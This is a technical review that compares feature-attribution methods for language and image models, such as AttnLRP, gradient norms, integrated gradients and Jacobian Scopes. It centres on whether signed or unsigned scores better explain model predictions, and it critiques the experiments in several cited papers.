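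One IFEval prompt asks for a Japan itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should count against the comma, so that word should have a negative score. Its score was not negative in this model, but it was clearly negative in the 4-billion-parameter model.

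A coding example shows the opposite problem. The task was to list the even digits between two numbers a and b, which could come in either order. The smallest model began its loop with "(a" where "(min" would have handled both orders. An earlier "(a" in the prompt had a high positive score, which suggests the model was copying it. The score was much lower in an 8-billion-parameter model.

Tan and colleagues sorted the mistakes by whether the model gave too little weight to relevant words, too much weight to irrelevant ones, or both. Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. The sorting depends a lot on judgement. Two annotators agreed on the pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases before discussing their criteria and in 83% afterwards, though the second figure was measured only on EvalPlus.

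The heatmap of word scores showed no clear explanation for 23 of the 57 mistakes in the appendix. In one, the model wrote "First" when it should have started its answer with a double angle bracket. The heatmap showed strong evidence for both, and "First" led by 5.25. Tan and colleagues had to follow the relevance through the layers to see how "First" had come out ahead. The evidence for the bracket rose sharply in layer 16 and briefly overtook that for "First", which then gained more in later layers. This describes how the mistake came about but doesn't really explain why the evidence for "First" was stronger.

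Many of the maths mistakes remained unexplained even with this extra step. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then chose "0" as the next digit instead of "1" (the correct value is about 1.415). No word in the prompt caused the arithmetic error, so scoring each word does little to explain it. In another maths case, most of the relevance went to the marker at the start of the text. Tan and colleagues leave such markers out when they scale the heatmaps, because the markers often get very large scores regardless of content.

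They also ran larger Qwen3 models on the smallest model's IFEval mistakes. The average score of the instruction words wasn't negative in the smallest model, but it was clearly negative in the larger ones. When a larger model corrected a mistake, the scores of the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far were all negative on average. When it didn't, the scores barely changed. The scores of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, also became more negative during training, with the biggest change early in fine-tuning.

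Tan and colleagues overstate the case when they take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. When a mistake is corrected, the target's lead becomes negative, and because AttnLRP scores roughly add up to that lead, some of them have to become more negative. The useful finding is that part of the change is in the instruction words, which would not have to happen if the model had merely become less likely to write commas in general.

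They conclude that the method gives informative signals in some cases but is not universally applicable. This cautious conclusion fits the results, especially since four out of five mistakes were never analyzed.

### Sixty mistakes and a plain gradient

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the LRP version from *XAI for Transformers* and with a baseline they call "Gradient". For 60 randomly chosen mistakes, they masked the highest-ranked words in the prompt one after another until the wrong word was no longer the model's first choice.

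| Method | Average number of words masked | Mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| LRP with fixed attention | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Tan and colleagues don't give a formula for the baseline, but they cite Simonyan and colleagues' paper on saliency maps for it. They cite the same paper elsewhere for gradient norms, and a different paper for gradient × input. Judging by these citations, the baseline was probably a norm without a sign.

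If so, the test puts the baseline at a disadvantage. Masking a word helps only if the word favoured the mistake. A signed score ranks those words first, whereas a norm also ranks highly the words that favoured the correct answer, and masking those makes the correct answer less likely. This is a fair criticism of the norm as a tool for repairing prompts. But AttnLRP also differs from a plain gradient in how it handles attention and normalisation, so the sign may account for only part of the gap. Ranking words by the absolute value of their AttnLRP scores would separate the effect of the sign from these other differences, but Tan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

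The success rates are also less impressive than they look. A mistake counted as removed if the model preferred any other word, even another wrong one. There is no comparison with masking random words, which would show how easily these predictions change.

For the prompt about commas, the appendix reports that the baseline gave its highest scores to words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP versions gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas". This seems to conflict with the finding that the smallest model neglected the word "commas". Both can be true if "commas" had a positive score, meaning that mentioning commas made a comma more likely. In that case it might help to reword the instruction without the word "commas", whereas if the score was near zero it would make more sense to emphasise the instruction. The appendix doesn't give the sign of the word's score.

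## Flipping a classifier's label: a test in which the gradient norm did best

When Tan and colleagues masked words until a model stopped making a mistake, a baseline that was probably an unsigned gradient norm required masking the most words. In a similar test by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, the contrastive gradient norm did best. This is the strongest evidence for relying on magnitude alone. It is also surprising, because knowing which words supported a classifier's decision should help to overturn it.

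### Mask, rewrite, repeat

The classifier is Gemma-2b, a small language model that labels texts, for example marking a film review "positive" or "negative". The label it outputs is the target, and the label with the second-highest logit is the foil. An attribution method ranks the words of the text by their contrastive scores. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then mask the top 10% and pass the text to another language model, the editor, which fills the gaps with words that suit the foil. If Gemma's label doesn't change, they repeat this with 20%, then 30%, up to 50%. They consider a method more faithful if fewer words have to be masked to change the label.

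To train an editor, they hid between 5% and 50% of the words in labelled texts and had a model restore the original from the label and the remaining words. They trained three editors, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6 billion parameters.

The editor's job is to keep the text natural, so that the label doesn't flip merely because the text is broken. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as unusual if Gemma found it less likely than 99% of the original texts. For a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, replacing words with an "unknown word" marker made 97.5% of the texts unusual, compared with 1.4% for the smallest editor. (Both figures are for words chosen by the L1 norm.)

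They also fine-tuned Gemma separately for each classification task. Hardly any text counted as unusual for the fine-tuned models, even with words deleted, and the attribution methods ranked in much the same order however the words were replaced.

### Results on two versions of Gemma

The table gives the average percentage of words masked with the smallest editor, for 200 texts from each data set. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole reviews, and AG-News contains news items on four topics. KernelSHAP estimates each word's contribution by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs for many randomly altered versions of the text.

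| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | Fine-tuned: IMDB | Fine-tuned: AG-News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | Instruction-tuned: IMDB | Instruction-tuned: AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L1 | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 46.6 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
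| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On film reviews and the fine-tuned model, both norms beat every other method, as they do with the two larger editors. Erasure does almost as well. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP do about as well as choosing words at random.

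The percentages understate the differences, because an attempt that never flips the label counts as 50%. On SST-2, masking by the L1 norm flipped 67.5% of the labels, compared with 56.5% for erasure, 32% for gradient × input and 22.5% for random choice. One can work out from these figures how many words the successful flips took. For the L1 norm, if m is the average for the flipped sentences,

0.675 × m + 0.325 × 50 = 33.5

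so m is about 26%. It is also about 26% for random choice, and only about 20% for gradient × input. The norm's advantage is therefore that it flips far more sentences, and not that it flips each one with fewer words. (This comparison is a little unfair to the norm, because the extra sentences it flips are probably the harder ones.)

The advantage nearly disappears on news topics. No method flipped more than a quarter of the fine-tuned model's labels there, so the test was unlikely to separate good methods from bad ones.

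On the instruction-tuned model, the L1 norm's lead over random choice on SST-2 also shrinks, from 11.1 points to 3.4. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh name erasure as the best method on that data set, but the norm flipped more labels with all three editors and needed slightly fewer words to do so with the largest. On IMDB, gradient × input did best. On AG-News, the L1 norm did slightly worse than random choice with every editor.

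Some of the AG-News figures for the instruction-tuned model must be wrong. With the largest editor, random choice flipped 17% of the labels. Even if every flip had taken only 10% of the words, the average would be 0.17 × 10 + 0.83 × 50 = 43.2%, but the paper gives 39.2%. The norm's figures in that column have the same problem.

### Why a score without a sign could win

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh don't test why the norms did so well. The editor replaces words instead of removing them, which may have helped. In "This is a good film", the word "is" may contribute little to the positive label, but changing it to "isn't" could reverse the label. A gradient norm can be high for such a word even when a signed score is near zero. This is unlikely to be the main reason, though, since the methods ranked similarly on the fine-tuned model when the words were deleted.

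Another possibility is that clear reviews contain few influential words that count against the label, so masking by gradient norm rarely wastes a mask on one. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* reports that SST-2 inputs average 20 tokens, so the first round of masking covers only about two. Comparing clear reviews with mixed ones would test this explanation, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh report only averages.

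The signs may also have been wrong. As in the grammar tests, a wrong sign can put an important word at the bottom of the ranking, an error that can't occur with a norm. The error would be especially serious here because the masking stops at 50%. If a signed score gives "masterpiece" a large negative value in a positive review, the word is never masked and the editor can't change it.

Erasure scores also have a sign, however, and on SST-2 the share of words erasure needed was only 2 percentage points higher than the L1 norm's. So having a sign is not a great handicap in itself. The problem may be the sign of gradient × input in particular, which the grammar tests on GPT-Neo already gave reason to distrust.

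A weak implementation probably explains part of the poor result for integrated gradients. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh averaged the gradients over only five steps, starting from a zero vector. They also rescaled the target's and foil's scores separately before subtracting, which they did only for integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, the two methods that did no better than chance on the fine-tuned model. This pattern is consistent with implementation problems but doesn't prove that they contributed to the poor results.

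Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh don't say whether they ranked the signed scores from most positive to most negative or by absolute value. If they used absolute values, every ranking in the table ignored the sign, so we can't infer from the norm's success whether a sign helps.

### The same score with and without its sign

To isolate the effect of the sign, one has to rank words by a signed score and again by its absolute value. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) did this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* for RoBERTa, an older model trained to fill gaps in text. They complain that papers often don't say which of the two scores they used, so readers have to check the code.

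They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each task. To make the model familiar with missing words, they masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of every training batch. This didn't lower its performance on complete texts.

They then masked the highest-ranked words step by step, recalculating the scores after each step because a word's importance can change once others are masked. The table shows how far the model's performance fell below its level with random masking, in percentage points averaged over all amounts of masking. Higher is better, and a negative number means the score did worse than random masking. The bAbI-2 data set consists of artificial question-answering problems. "Leave one out" is a form of erasure that replaces one word at a time with the mask.

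| Score | SST-2: signed | SST-2: absolute | bAbI-2: signed | bAbI-2: absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L1 | – | 12.1 | – | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Leave one out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |

Discarding the sign of gradient × input improves its results on both data sets. On SST-2 it goes from worse than random to clearly better than random. The other two scores do much worse without their signs, but with their signs they do far better than the gradient norm.

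This supports the idea that noisy signs made gradient × input do poorly on Gemma, at least on the same film reviews. Madsen and colleagues call its poor result surprising, because integrated gradients also multiplies gradients by the input. They suggest that integrated gradients might do even better without the multiplication. The table suggests a simpler explanation, that the sign from a single gradient is unreliable and averaging twenty gradients makes it much more reliable.

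They used twenty steps, again with a zero baseline. So the zero baseline alone probably doesn't explain why integrated gradients failed on Gemma. The five steps, the rescaling or the model itself could be the cause.

Madsen and colleagues warn that comparing signed with absolute scores may be unfair. With a signed score, masking can push the model towards the opposite label, so its accuracy can fall below chance. But in label flipping, pushing the model to the opposite label is the goal, and on RoBERTa a good signed score did this much better than a norm.

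The results may not fully carry over to Gemma, because leave-one-out works better on a model trained to handle masks, and Gemma had no such training.

### Planted shortcuts

Both tests judge a score by the effect of changing the text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* instead modifies the training data so that certain added words determine the label, then checks whether a score identifies those words.

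In the simplest version, a special token "#0" always means label 0 and "#1" always means label 1. In a harder version, both tokens are present, and the text has label 0 if "#0" comes first and label 1 if "#1" does. The altered data sets are 20% larger than the originals, and the shortcut alone determines the labels of the added texts. BERT models trained on the altered data correctly classified over 99.6% of new texts with shortcuts, while models trained on the original data got 50%. This is good evidence that the models relied on the planted tokens, whereas the grammar tests could not show as much about their deciding words.

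A score gets full marks if it ranks the planted tokens highest. Signed scores rank tokens by how strongly they support the predicted label, which could count against them in the version with two ordered tokens. If "#0" comes first, the model may treat "#1" as weak evidence for label 1, and a signed score would then correctly rank "#1" low. But the test requires both tokens in the top two, because the label depends on both. A norm would rank both high, since the model is sensitive to each.

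Some of the most popular set-ups did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well on BERT. Details such as whether one takes an L1 norm or a dot product with the input could significantly affect performance.

The paper also gives an example from SST-2 in which the methods score the word "eastwood" very differently in a sentence about a film. The L2 gradient norm gives it the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input gives it the lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. Someone who suspects that the model associates certain names with a label can't tell from these scores whether that's true. The highest and lowest scores are compatible, because a word that counts strongly against the label would get a high gradient norm and a low gradient × input score.

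### Images: when the test itself hides the sign

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, found that which attribution score does best can depend on whether the network was trained on damaged inputs. They blackened the pixels of a photograph from highest score to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and recorded the logit of the predicted class each time. A good score makes the logit fall quickly in the first order and slowly in the second, so they measured the area between the two curves.

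They did this for an ordinary network and for one whose training included partly blackened images. The table gives the areas for Food101, a data set of food photographs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added.

| Score | Ordinary training: signed | Ordinary training: absolute | Blackened images in training: signed | Blackened images in training: absolute |
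|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 15.5 | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 22.6 | 67.7 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad × input | 30.3 | 23.7 | 69.4 | 27.0 |

On the ordinary network, gradient × input and integrated gradients did better without their signs. On the other network, all three scores did more than twice as well with their signs as without them. Signed scores also won on the two other image data sets after this training. (The paper gives gradient × input without its sign exactly the same areas as the magnitude of the plain gradient, on both networks, which may be a copying error.)

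Brocki and Chung explain the change by the effect of blackening pixels with negative scores. This removes evidence against the class, so the logit should rise. It did rise on the retrained network, but on the ordinary one it fell immediately, presumably because the black dots disturbed the network enough to hide the benefit of removing that evidence. They conclude that signs that change rapidly from pixel to pixel may describe the network correctly, although others had attributed them to faulty methods.

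This is plausible, but the training also changed the network. It could have made the gradients smoother and their signs more accurate, in which case the signs on the ordinary network might really have been inaccurate. The SmoothGrad result somewhat supports this reading, because averaging over noisy copies was enough to make its signed version win even on the ordinary network, where the disturbance from black pixels was the same for every score.

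Disturbance of this kind is a less convincing explanation for the norm's success on Gemma, since the editors kept the texts natural.

### Restoring the sign to a magnitude score

A more recent experiment starts from a score that mostly uses magnitude and adds the sign. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) move from a black image to the actual one in 200 steps. At each step, they divide the change in the network's output among the pixels, giving larger shares to pixels with larger squared gradients. All the shares are positive, so every pixel's score for that step has the same sign as the change in the output. A pixel can still end up with a negative total if it gets its largest shares when the output falls.

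In the signed variant, each share also takes the sign of the pixel's own gradient. The table gives the results for ResNet101, and the changes go in the same direction on all six networks tested.

| Measure | Default | With gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object (IoU) | 0.162 | 0.251 |
| F1 score for the object's pixels | 0.242 | 0.347 |
| Share of pixels classified correctly | 0.658 | 0.524 |
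| Confidence as top pixels are added (higher is better) | 0.489 | 0.311 |
| Confidence as top pixels are removed (lower is better) | 0.327 | 0.700 |

With the sign, the maps matched the object better on two of the three localisation measures, but they were worse at identifying pixels that change the output and less stable when the image changed slightly. The earlier tests on images would suggest the opposite, because in them a sign was hardly needed to find the object but was needed to predict the effect of an intervention.

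Myana and colleagues think the sign of a background pixel's gradient varies along the path, so its shares cancel out, while an object's pixels affect the output more consistently in one direction. The default score keeps the background pixels, and because the network responds to them, this score does better in tests that remove or add pixels. If this is right, the sign mainly serves here to filter out inconsistent gradients.

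The better localisation may come from the way the maps are scored. To compare a map with the object's outline, Myana and colleagues rescale its values to run from 0 to 1, mark every pixel above a threshold, and average the results over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. If a signed map has equally strong positive and negative values, a pixel with a score of zero lands at 0.5, so it counts as part of the object at nearly half the thresholds. Suppose the object fills 35% of the image, and a useless map marks the whole image at half the thresholds and nothing at the other half. Its average overlap would be 0.175, which is higher than the default method's 0.162, and it would classify 50% of the pixels correctly. The share of correctly classified pixels fell from 66% to 52%, as one would expect if the signed maps marked too much background in this way.

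The loss of fidelity doesn't depend on these thresholds and is the more reliable result. It favors magnitude over sign, but only when the sign comes from single gradients, and such signs had already proved unreliable for RoBERTa.

### Large gradients in the wrong place

Even so, a large gradient may not mark something the model uses. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images from two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information about the class.

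In networks trained in the ordinary way, the gradient magnitudes highlighted both blocks. The gradient is large where the digit is, but also where the digit appears in other images. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, and they proved that it happens in a simplified version of the task.

In their tests on real images, the gradient magnitudes of ordinary networks were sometimes very poor at separating informative pixels from uninformative ones, although they worked for a small network that reads house numbers. The gradients of networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes did reasonably well on the real images, and on the two-block images they highlighted only the digit. Whether a large gradient marks something important therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, as it seems to for the two versions of Gemma.

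## Finding the context that mattered: scores designed without a sign

Flipping a classifier's label means pushing it in one direction, so an attribution score's sign should help. But if someone only wants to know which parts of a long text a prediction depended on, the score's size may be enough, and some questions of this kind have no sign to find.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three scores for finding the words that influenced a prediction. All three are norms, but only one measures something without a sign.

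### One formula, three scores

A language model computes its logits from its final hidden state y. For each input word, the Jacobian J is a table of the rates at which every number in y changes as each coordinate of the word's embedding changes. With 2,000 numbers per list, the table has four million entries. To avoid computing them all, Liu and colleagues choose a direction v in the space of hidden states and compute

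influence = ‖vᵀJ‖₂

Here vᵀJ is the gradient of the dot product v · y, so one backward pass gives every word's score. Because the score is an L2 norm, it measures how far a small change to the word's embedding could push y along v, in either direction.

For the Semantic Scope, v is the target's fixed output vector. The dot product v · y is then the target's logit, so this score is the plain L2 gradient norm. In one example, the smallest Llama 3.2 model predicts that a person is "liberal", and "Columbia" gets a high score. When the target is "conservative", "the South" gets high scores. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of possible political bias.

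They may well be right, but "Columbia" could get the same score if it made "liberal" less likely. Readers supply the direction from what they know of the stereotype. A better test would be to replace "Columbia" with another university and check whether "liberal" becomes less likely. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe the Semantic Scope as highlighting inputs that increase a logit, but a norm doesn't show whether an input increases or decreases it.

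### Why a change in the whole prediction has no sign

The Fisher Scope measures how much a word can change the probabilities of all possible next words together. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the present prediction and q the prediction after a small change to the word's embedding, then

KL(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

This KL divergence is 0 when the two predictions are the same and positive otherwise. With no change to the embedding, it is therefore at its minimum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero. Its gradient norm would be 0 for every word in the prompt.

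Suppose a model has only two possible next words and gives each a probability of 50%. Raising the first word's lead by 0.1 changes the probabilities to about 52.5% and 47.5%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.00125. Lowering the lead by 0.1 gives the same value. A change of 0.2 in either direction gives about 0.005, four times as much.

So the divergence grows with the square of the change. For small changes, it is half the variance of the logit changes, with each word weighted by its probability. In the example, one logit moves 0.05 above the average change and the other 0.05 below it. The variance is 0.0025, and half of that is 0.00125. Reversing the change to the embedding reverses every logit change but leaves the variance the same.

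Removing a word altogether doesn't produce a sign either, because the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the word can't be negative. We get a sign only when we measure the change in a particular next word's probability, since the removal makes some next words more likely and others less likely.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Liu and colleagues added up the sensitivity over all directions of the hidden state. That took one backward pass per direction, and scoring one French translation took 153 seconds on a CPU, compared with 1.4 seconds for the Temperature Scope. The revised version uses only the direction in which a small change to y alters the prediction most. In the smallest Llama 3.2 model, this direction accounts for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, but using up to 256 directions barely improved the test results.

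If only two next words have any real probability, the Fisher Scope ranks the input words exactly as the L2 contrastive gradient norm does, because the most sensitive direction is the difference between the two candidates' output vectors. The contrastive norm is therefore a good measure of how much an input word could change the odds between two candidates.

### Confidence can rise or fall

For the Temperature Scope, v is the direction of y itself, and the score is the gradient norm of y's length. Making y longer without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor. If two logits are 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Doubling the length makes the logits 4 and 2 and the probabilities 88% and 12%. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the length as the model's confidence. (It is an incomplete measure, because confidence can also change when y's direction does.)

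Unlike the KL divergence, confidence can go up or down. In a detective story, a clear clue might raise a model's confidence about who the killer is and a second suspect might lower it, yet both could get the same Temperature score.

If y's direction is held fixed, entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, ranks the words the same way as y's length does. Its gradient is then the gradient of the length times a negative number, which is the same for every word. The norm removes the minus sign, so the scores don't show whether they explain the model's confidence or its uncertainty. Swapping target and foil in the contrastive norm also reverses only the gradient's sign, so the scores stay the same.

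Liu and colleagues recommend this score for series of numbers. When Llama continued a series from the Lorenz system, a chaotic model from atmospheric science, its prediction was a bell-shaped distribution over about twenty numbers. The true next value was 84, but explaining the logit of "84" would cover only one of the plausible values, whereas the length of y affects the width of the whole distribution.

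The highest Temperature scores went to earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one, which suggests that the model picked out similar patterns. The size of the scores is enough to support that idea, but finding out which stretches made the forecast narrower would require a sign.

### Ablation tests on six models

Liu and colleagues tested the revised scores on 1,000 passages from each of two data sets. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the full context. IWSLT2017 contains German passages from TED talks with their English translations, and the task was to predict the last English word. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and combined the drops in the correct word's log-probability into one figure. The table gives the size of the drop, so higher is better.

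| Model and data set | Random | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IWSLT | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LAMBADA | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IWSLT | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
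| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IWSLT | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 3 1B, IWSLT | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
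| Gemma 3 4B, IWSLT | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

In each row, they compared their best score with the better of the two established methods, integrated gradients and input × gradient. Their best score was always Fisher or Temperature, and it was significantly better in 10 of the 12 rows. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with the larger Gemma model. Choosing the best of three scores after seeing the results gives their method a small advantage, but the Fisher Scope alone has a higher average than both established methods in 11 rows.

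However, Liu and colleagues had also turned both established methods into norms. For gradient × input, they took the L2 norm of the coordinate-by-coordinate products instead of their sum. If the products are 3 and −3, the usual score is 0, but the norm is about 4.2. They did the same with integrated gradients, so none of the scores in the table has a sign.

The comparison therefore can't show whether a sign would have helped. In Madsen and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa, restoring the sign greatly improved integrated gradients but made gradient × input worse, so its effect here is hard to predict. In their limitations section, Liu and colleagues discuss the linear approximation, the fact that the method ignores the model's internal structure, and the computing resources backward passes require, but not the missing sign.

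The Semantic Scope beats input × gradient in six rows and loses in the other six, so the advantage of the Fisher and Temperature Scopes seems to come from the choice of what to explain. Liu and colleagues are surprised that scores that ignore the correct word predict drops in its probability so well. They suggest that the words that change the whole prediction are also the ones its likely outcomes depend on most.

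Another possible reason is that the Semantic Scope and both established methods explain a single logit. Part of the change in that logit may be common to all logits, and this shared part cancels in the log-probability that the test measures. It doesn't affect the Fisher Scope either, because adding the same amount to every logit change doesn't alter their variance. The comparison doesn't include a gradient norm of the correct word's log-probability, which would show how much this matters.

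When Liu and colleagues replaced words with a padding token instead of zeros, one of their scores came first or tied for first in all twelve cases. The change reversed the result for translation with the larger Gemma model, which means the exception there depended on what replaced the words. On the smaller Gemma, the five attribution scores ended up within 0.02 of one another.

### Running the model without its context

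Running the model a second time without the context can also recover part of the direction. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PECoRe. In one example, a model translated a sentence about a "26-00 win" into French. Without context, it wrote "26". When the preceding sentence said that the games started at 10:00, it wrote "26:00", as if the score were a time.

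PECoRe first looks for words in the translation that depend on the context. It computes the model's predictions for the same translation with and without the earlier sentences and selects the words where the predictions differ most. It then scores the context words with an L2 gradient norm, which pointed to "10:00" in this example.

The first step matters because models often don't need the context. After training on texts with context, the larger of the two OpusMT translation models tested translated 83% of the ambiguous pronouns in one test set correctly, but it needed the context to do so for only 58%. Its other correct translations often matched a habit such as defaulting to the masculine.

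Sarti and colleagues compared several ways of finding the context-sensitive words. One is the likelihood ratio, the word's probability with context divided by the sum of its probabilities with and without it. A value above 0.5 means the context made the word more likely, so this measure has a direction. The KL divergence between the predictions with and without context has no direction, but it did as well or better overall. The share of the total gradient norm that falls on the context did poorly.

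Gradient norms were the most robust method tested for tracing these words back to the context. However, they were compared only with attention weights, and the results varied a lot from sentence to sentence.

One of the two versions of Sarti and colleagues' contrastive gradient norm isn't contrastive as written. It takes the gradient of the difference between the word's probability with context and its probability without context. The probability without context doesn't depend on the context words, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. The score is therefore just the plain gradient norm of the probability with context.

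The other version uses the gradient of the KL divergence between the two predictions. This gradient doesn't vanish, because the predictions already differ. A small change to a context word can increase or decrease the divergence, so here the norm does discard a sign.

### Citing the documents behind an answer

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapts PECoRe to models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Its method, MIRAGE, finds the words in an answer that depend on the documents, scores every word in the documents, and cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring words.

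MIRAGE does use a contrastive gradient norm. The target is the word the model wrote, and the foil is the word it would have preferred at that point without the documents. Both probabilities come from the same prompt, with the documents included, so the foil's gradient doesn't disappear. The formula differs from Yin and Neubig's in using probabilities instead of logits and L2 instead of L1. (If the model would have preferred the same word anyway, target and foil are identical and every score is 0.)

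This choice of foil supplies a direction for the documents as a whole. Without them, the foil is the model's first choice. If the target is the first choice with them, the documents together must have moved the model from foil to target. (When the model samples its words at random, as it did in one of the tests, the target may not be its first choice.)

But individual words can push in the opposite direction from the context as a whole. Suppose the context consists of the three words of the linear model. Together they raise the target's lead from 0 to 1, even though word two lowers it. Word one raises the lead, but the contrastive norm gives both words the same score.

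A score without a sign could produce a wrong citation. Suppose one document dates a bridge to 1912 and another to 1913. The model answers 1912 but would have guessed 1913 without the documents. The second document is evidence against the answer, but its "1913" may have a high norm, and MIRAGE would then cite it in support of 1912. In their own illustration, Qi and colleagues describe the word "few" in a document as promoting "smaller" over "PC", but the norm alone can't show which of the two it promotes.

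Such errors may be rare in practice. People judged whether a document supported an answer in 1,144 test examples across five languages. MIRAGE's results matched their judgments 83.4% of the time when it used the top 5% of document words and no labelled examples, and 86.7% after Qi and colleagues tuned one threshold on 142 labelled examples. A much larger model trained to classify whether one text follows from another reached 84.2% with machine translation. These averages don't show how well MIRAGE handles documents that contradict each other.

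Qi and colleagues also compared MIRAGE with asking the model to cite its own sources in longer answers. MIRAGE raised the F1 score, which combines the share of citations that were right with the share of needed citations that were present, from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2. These citations were evaluated by the text-comparison model instead of people, and Qi and colleagues warn that similar wording can mislead it.

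In one example from Qi and colleagues, an answer claimed that entering a code prevents false alarms, while the document said only that a code stops an alarm that is already sounding. The text-comparison model and the model's own citation both attributed the claim to the document, but MIRAGE cited nothing. They count this as a success because the document doesn't support the claim. But the model may have used the document and misread it, in which case a faithful score should have pointed to it.

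Qi and colleagues note that MIRAGE could replace the gradient norm in its second step with other attribution methods, including ALTI-Logit. With a signed score, MIRAGE could cite only documents whose words favoured the answer and separately list those that counted against it, if the signs were right.

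## When a signed score gives the wrong direction: integrated gradients and SHAP

Separating the documents that favour an answer from those that count against it requires a signed score whose signs are right. With integrated gradients and SHAP, two popular signed scores, the scores of all the words are guaranteed to add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline. This gives the signs a definite meaning, but a positive score doesn't imply that increasing a feature would increase the output, though many users expect it to.

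### Averaging the gradient along a path

Gradient × input uses only the gradient at the actual input, so it can mislead where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

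Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. The score of coordinate k is

IG_k = (x_k − x′_k) × average of ∂f/∂x_k along the line

and a word's score is the sum over the coordinates of its embedding. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

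That is exactly how much the output changes between baseline and input. The same holds with many features, a property known as completeness:

sum of all scores = f(x) − f(x′)

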